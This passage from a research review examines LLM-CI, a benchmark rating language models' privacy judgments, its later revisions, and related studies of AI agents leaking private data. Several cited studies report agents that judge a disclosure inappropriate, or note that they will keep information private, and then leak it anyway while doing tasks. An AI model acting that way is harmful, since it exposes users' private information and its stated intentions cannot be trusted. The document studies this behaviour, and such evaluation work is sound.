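| 13B | strongly acceptable | strongly unacceptable |
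| 7B with DPO | strongly unacceptable | somewhat acceptable |
| 13B with DPO | strongly acceptable | somewhat acceptable |

The passages agree only on the plain 7B model. The passage on size, if right, would mean that DPO made no difference to this flow, while the one on DPO would mean that size made none. A third example, also set in an emergency, slightly supports an effect of size. For information about when the owner is home, the plain 7B model answered "strongly unacceptable" and the plain 13B model "somewhat acceptable". But that example concerns a different flow and doesn't include the DPO versions. Until someone checks the original replies, the heart-rate example is not good evidence for either effect.

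### Whether a rating predicts an action

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues hope that developers will use LLM-CI to build models that don't reveal information inappropriately. For that to work, how a model rates a flow must be related to what it does with information. ConfAIde had already given reason to doubt this in 2023, when ChatGPT revealed secrets that it had said a character should keep.

In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) directly tested the connection between what models say about privacy and what they do. They collected 493 information flows that violate privacy norms, from US regulations, research papers and crowd workers. Each flow specifies all five parameters, although the LLM-CI paper criticises the benchmark for specifying only three. The researchers turned each flow into a short story, and then into a record of an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as email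 and a calendar) at work. In one, a user asks for help with an email to their manager, and the calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter from another company. The model first answered whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and then separately wrote the email or message that completed the task.

| Model | Correctly called the flow unacceptable | Leaked the information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
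| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

Llama 3 8B had the worst judgment but leaked the least, so the ranking by judgment was useless as a guide to the ranking by conduct. This doesn't mean that bad judgment protects privacy, since the model was also less helpful and sometimes put off sending anything. Adding a request for privacy to the prompt raised its judgment score to 71.8% but barely changed its leakage.

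The correct answer in this test is always "no", so a model could score 100% by objecting to everything. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this weakness by pairing every inappropriate flow with an appropriate one involving the same image. GPT-5 judged 89.7% of the agent cases correctly. Its scores imply that it recognised about 84% of the inappropriate flows, but when it acted, it leaked the image in 56.9% of them. Other models did worse.

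Part of the reason seems to be that Mistral Large 3 could often make the right judgment but didn't apply it unless told to. When Wang and Zhang told it to check an action against privacy norms first, it leaked the image in 29.6% of inappropriate cases, down from 82.1%, and still shared the image in 92.0% of the cases where it should.

*AgentTell* (2026) reports 1,383 sessions in which web-browsing agents wrote in their notes that they would not share what they had learned. In 784 of those sessions, they revealed it anyway. Claude, for instance, noted that it would continue without telling a new website about the user's subscription. It then opened the help page for that subscription, which showed the website which subscription the user had. The agent meant to keep the information private but failed to see that its action would reveal it. Asking a model to rate whether sharing information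 is acceptable can't detect that kind of failure.

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the ten LLM-CI models, the later evidence is mixed. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) used the model's internal activity to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate flows almost perfectly. Yet the model disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, only half of which called for secrecy. The researchers conclude that the model represents privacy norms but doesn't reliably follow them. That conclusion may be too strong, because their artificial examples differed in both recipient and condition, and the internal signal could partly reflect the wording. In *Loose Lips* (2026), by contrast, Llama models leaked least in conversations between agents, but they also completed the fewest tasks. That fits the caution LLM-CI found, though completing fewer tasks may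 also have given the models fewer opportunities to leak.

Newer models still leak private information. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), the lowest leak rate on the PrivacyLens tasks was 38.3%, but a different and possibly stricter model judged the leaks, so the figure isn't comparable with those from 2024. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday tasks and access to a user's messages, calendar and notes. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, though both completed most tasks. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause leaks, so these rates can be used to compare agents but not to predict everyday behaviour.

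A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. In *AgentCIScope*, Claude Opus 5 leaked less when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code than in another agent program, OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own toolkit. A rating from the model alone can't predict such differences. None of these studies used LLM-CI's vignettes, so ratings of smart-home flows might predict behavior better in a smart home. Anyone relying on them for that would need to test it first.

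### How later training changes privacy behaviour

LLM-CI's comparisons raise the question of how much further training can change a model's privacy norms. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless-looking data can change them drastically. They wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies: one in which the assistant looks through the user's emails and files without asking, and one in which it asks permission first. The first kind of reply contained no privacy violations, because an office assistant may reasonably use this information without asking.

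The researchers trained copies of the same models on each set and tested them on PrivacyLens by having them choose between sharing and withholding information. The models that had learned to act without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy. GPT-4o mini, another of the ten LLM-CI models, lost up to 98.1%. The models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%. Since the requests and the training method were the same, the difference must come from what the models learned from the replies about using information.

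Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. GPT-4o mini lost 24.3% of its accuracy after training on conversations about emotions, 17.1% after customer-service chats and 20.2% after computer code that printed its internal variables. It lost only 1.7% after training on school mathematics problems. After the emotional and customer-service data, scores on a test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, so a developer who ran only standard safety tests would have missed the drop in accuracy.

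Goel and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results don't settle whether it made the tulu models stricter or more permissive. But the results make it doubtful that "alignment" has any single effect on privacy norms, because two sets of well-meant examples had such different effects. An LLM-CI result may also no longer hold after further training, so a company that tests GPT-4o mini and then trains it on customer-service chats would need to test it again.

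## From encoded norms to privacy bias, 2025 and 2026

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu revised the 2024 paper substantially in February and December 2025 and published it in 2026. They kept most of the experiment but changed their account of what a model's ratings measure.

### Three versions of one paper

The February 2025 revision no longer lists Lacalamita as an author. It replaced the term "encoded norm" with "privacy bias" and presented the method as a way to evaluate privacy in the text that models learned from. It kept the smart-home vignettes, dropped those about children's devices, and added the vignettes from ConfAIde, which come with human ratings. Its heatmaps cover GPT-4o mini and six of the tulu models, but not Llama 3.1 8B.

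The revision also helps resolve the contradiction in the 2024 results about a fitness tracker that shares its owner's heart rate with family in an emergency. It repeats only the account in which the models split by size, with both 7B models rejecting the flow and both 13B models accepting it. That account is therefore more likely to be right, though the original replies would be better evidence.

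In December 2025 the paper's title changed to *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, which no longer mentions training data. This version presents privacy bias as a metric for auditing. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend the metric to developers who want to know a model's social effects, companies choosing a model for a particular setting, and policymakers assessing models already in use. The paper also includes Llama again, alongside GPT-4o mini.

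The journal, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, marks the paper's software as available, functional and reproduced. "Reproduced" means that reviewers obtained the main results by running the software themselves. This is good evidence that the results follow from the code, but the reviewers' run relied on the same assumptions as the original.

### Privacy bias and its delta

Privacy bias is simply the appropriateness rating that a model gives an information flow. If a model consistently calls it "somewhat acceptable" for a sleep monitor to send its owner's location to the police with consent, that rating is its privacy bias for the flow, even if everyone agrees with it. The privacy bias delta compares the rating with an expected value, such as a survey average. For one flow it is

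$$\Delta = b - e$$

where $b$ is the model's rating and $e$ is the expected value on the same scale. If the model's rating is 1 and the survey average is 0.4, the delta is 0.6, so the model is more permissive than the respondents. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu treat a delta other than zero as a possible sign of a privacy violation.

The word "bias" is a little misleading here. In statistics, bias is a systematic deviation from the true value, which is closer to what the delta measures. In *Subtleties in Applying Contextual Integrity to Language Models*, slides for an industry talk, Duddu describes privacy bias as a skew from an expected value and adds that researchers can measure it without knowing that value. These claims conflict, because measuring a skew requires knowing the value it departs from. The published definition avoids this problem by making privacy bias the rating alone. "Privacy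 bias" is also an improvement on "encoded norm", since a norm is an expectation that people in a setting share, and a model's rating doesn't establish that anyone shares it.

Positive and negative deltas can cancel out when averaged. If people rate one flow 0 and the model rates it 1, while people rate another flow 1 and the model rates it 0, the deltas are +1 and −1. Their average is zero, although the model was off by 1 both times. The average of the absolute differences is 1, which correctly reflects the size of the errors. An audit should also report their direction, because a model that is too permissive may disclose a secret, and one that is too strict may keep information from a doctor who needs it.

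### The comparison with ConfAIde

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu calculated deltas by giving models the ConfAIde vignettes and comparing the answers with the human ratings. They averaged each model's answers instead of applying the majority rule. According to Duddu, most prompts should ideally have a delta close to zero, and the results differed with model size, DPO and compression.

Looking at the prompts separately would reveal the two errors in the example above. But errors can also cancel within a single vignette, when contradictory answers average out to exactly the human rating. Duddu shows this situation on a slide, with answers scattered widely around the expected value, and warns that bias can't be measured reliably there. The majority rule would usually exclude such a vignette, so it is odd that the ConfAIde test doesn't use that rule.

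The question also differs, because all eleven ConfAIde wordings ask how much *people* would agree that a scenario meets their privacy expectations, the approach the 2024 paper criticised. The ConfAIde delta therefore measures how well a model predicts human ratings rather than how its own ratings compare with them.

### Reordering the options

The most serious gap in the 2024 test of prompt sensitivity was that it always listed the answer options in the same order. The revisions fixed this by pairing each of the eleven wordings with three random orders of the options. This makes 33 prompts per vignette, and at least 30 of them must produce valid answers. On the project's website, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that both paraphrasing and reordering changed the ratings considerably.

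If a model picked options at random, a vignette would pass the simple majority threshold about 0.03% of the time with 33 prompts, compared with 6% with eleven.

Three orders may still be too few to catch a model that always picks the first option. If all eleven wordings share the same three random orders, there is a 52% chance that at least two of the orders start with the same option. The model would then give that rating in at least 22 of its 33 replies, enough for a simple majority. If each wording gets its own random orders, the model's chance of reaching a majority falls to about 0.03%. The website's description, "three random Likert scale orders per prompt", seems to mean separate orders but is ambiguous. Five orders, each starting with a different option, would remove the problem, because such a model would then give each rating a fifth of the time.

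*PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University (Lacalamita, 2026), tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B on information flows in education. Its software rewrote prompts with different grammar, typing errors or dialects while trying to preserve their meaning. Grammatical changes had minimal effects, which is reassuring for LLM-CI. But typing errors and dialect significantly shifted the ratings, and all three models became more restrictive.

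Voting across wordings can't correct for a shift like that. LLM-CI's prompts are all in tidy standard English, so a model could pass the test by giving the same rating every time and still be stricter with someone who types carelessly or writes in a dialect. Lacalamita suggests two possible causes: a misspelling can split a familiar word into pieces the model rarely saw in training, and training on human preferences can reward standard English over other varieties.

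For decisions about disclosure, the most common answer may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a model's behaviour can vary even with an identical prompt. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes CIMemories benchmark results for GPT-5, an older model. Its privacy violations reached 9.6% over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because it leaked different details each time. A model that leaks someone's diagnosis in one run out of five has still disclosed it, but a majority rule would record only that the model usually kept it private.

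### An apparent reversal about advertising

GPT-4o mini's ratings of flows for advertising or indefinite storage appear to have reversed. In 2024, the model rated them "somewhat" or "strongly unacceptable". The February 2025 revision described ratings of these conditions as similar to those in the human survey, and Duddu's slides list both as conditions GPT-4o mini rates inappropriate. But on the website for the published paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu write that GPT-4o mini rates these flows "somewhat" to "strongly acceptable" across all senders, recipients and types of information, while Llama rates them "somewhat unacceptable". The website doesn't mention the earlier result.

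Neither a reversed colour scale in the heatmap nor swapped model names would explain this. A reversed scale would also have flipped the ratings for consent, but according to the website, both models accept flows with consent. Swapped names would mean that Llama accepts advertising, which would contradict the 2024 results for Llama.

The change in method could explain the difference. In 2024 GPT-4o mini was tested with only three wordings, all with the options in the same order, so its ratings may have depended on that order. OpenAI may also have updated the model, or the summary on the website may be wrong. If reordering the options caused the difference, this is the project's best example of why reordering was needed, and the 2024 ratings for GPT-4o mini are unreliable well beyond advertising. Until someone compares the original replies, it isn't safe to cite either result as the norm the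 model expresses.

### Whether consistent answers reveal the training data

The February 2025 revision treated consistent ratings as evidence about the models' training data. Because the models generally favoured flows with consent, it concluded that this data was strongly biased towards informed consent. It added that this was unsurprising, because privacy laws and earlier research also emphasise consent.

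That explanation is plausible, but the paper's own comparison of plain and compressed models is strong evidence against the general inference. Compression happens after training, so both versions of a model learned from the same text. Yet the plain models rated it "strongly acceptable" for a fitness tracker to share its owner's eating habits with the owner's social media accounts if the privacy policy permitted it, while the compressed models rated it "strongly unacceptable". Both ratings were consistent enough to pass the test, but they can't both be a reliable guide to what the training text contained.

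The authors suggest that different ways of optimising a model make it learn different aspects of its training data. That could explain the effect of DPO, which trains the model on additional data, but not the effect of compression, from which the model learns nothing new.

Even when a preference comes from training, the rating doesn't show which part of training produced it. A tulu model could have picked up its preference for consent from ordinary web pages, from the ChatGPT conversations in its instruction data, or from the pairs of replies used for DPO. Wang, Xiong and Shu found that Llama 3.1 8B represents privacy norms internally, which makes it more likely that some ratings reflect something learned, but their finding doesn't identify the source either.

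Duddu later listed the whole inference as an open question. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to an output, are more promising than membership inference. Membership inference estimates whether a particular document was in the training data, which would not be enough because a model can learn the same bias from many sources. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, with the passages about consent removed for one copy, and see whether that copy's ratings were less consistent. Goel and colleagues' experiments on further training already show that data can change privacy judgments. Working backwards from a judgment to the data is harder, because many datasets could produce the same judgment.

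### The position paper and its four tenets

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu presented *Position*, their criticism of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It reduces the theory to four tenets:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
2. Appropriate flows conform with privacy norms.
3. Five parameters define an information flow.
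4. The CI heuristic assesses whether norms are ethically legitimate.

The paper checks nine earlier studies against these tenets. Only CI-Bench, a benchmark for AI assistants, satisfies the first, and none satisfies the second or fourth. Seven satisfy the third, including PrivacyLens but not ConfAIde.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to studies that cite contextual integrity but measure something else, such as whether a model leaks sensitive data, obeys a law or shares as little as possible. Duddu gives two examples of why sharing less isn't the same as privacy. It may be inappropriate for a hospital to give a pharmaceutical company only a patient's name and diagnosis, but appropriate for a nurse to give a physician the patient's entire record. In their position paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that many studies use "context" to mean the details of one task. In the theory, a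 context is a whole sphere of life, such as education, with its own roles, activities, norms and values.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu are right that researchers should describe a test of compliance with health-privacy law as a measure of compliance. But the second tenet is very hard for any large benchmark to satisfy. If neither laws nor surveys can stand in for norms, someone has to establish the norms first. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that this may require deliberation among researchers, government and industry, which is impractical for 6,912 smart-home flows. They do accept that partial uses of the theory can be valuable, provided that researchers don't claim to have measured privacy as the theory defines it.

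LLM-CI was not among the nine studies, and it meets the position paper's tenets only in part. It satisfies the first tenet because its questions are about appropriateness, and the vignettes from the device surveys specify all five parameters. But the position paper also calls for senders and recipients to have social roles, such as doctor or teacher, and a refrigerator hardly has one. The ConfAIde comparison is a clearer problem, since its vignettes fail the third tenet by the authors' own assessment.

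On the second tenet, the 2024 paper did much the same thing that the position paper criticises. It called a model's ratings "norms" and compared them with crowd ratings. The change to "privacy bias" fixes the first problem. On the fourth tenet, the February 2025 revision recommends the CI heuristic for later discussion of the biases it finds but doesn't apply it. The position paper marked down three studies for deliberately leaving legitimacy out of scope, so LLM-CI would fail by the same standard.

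### Choosing the expected value

An auditor who wants to calculate a delta still has to choose an expected value. Laws are hard to use for this because they usually permit or forbid a flow, while the model's answers are on a five-point scale. If "permitted" counts as 2, a model that answers "somewhat acceptable" has a delta of −1 and looks too strict. If "permitted" counts as 1, the same answer has a delta of zero.

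Survey averages fit the scale better, but they can hide disagreement. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues asked 94 users to evaluate language models' responses to privacy-sensitive scenarios and found that they often disagreed about the same response. Suppose half of a survey's respondents rate a flow −2 and the other half rate it 2. The average is 0, so a model that answers "neutral" has a delta of zero even though no respondent gave that rating. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu rejected averaging a model's ratings for much the same reason. An auditor could instead report the share of respondents who gave the model's rating or one next to it. The 94 users judged whole responses, though, so people may agree more about LLM-CI's one-sentence vignettes.

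*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* gives reasons not to ask another model for the expected value, even though doing so would be cheaper. The models that acted as judges sometimes overlooked obviously private data such as credit card details, or treated clients' first names as harmless when participants did not. The study recommends separating tasks that have an objective answer from those where people's preferences legitimately differ. Whether a toy maker's practice complies with COPPA is mostly an objective question, but people can legitimately disagree about whether a sleep monitor should send locations to the police.

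The answer to the second kind of question may also depend on the country. Duddu lists conflicts between places and cultures as an unsolved problem for the delta. Everyone who rated the smart-home flows in the original survey was American, so a company that sells sleep monitors in the Netherlands would need Dutch ratings before it could interpret a model's delta.
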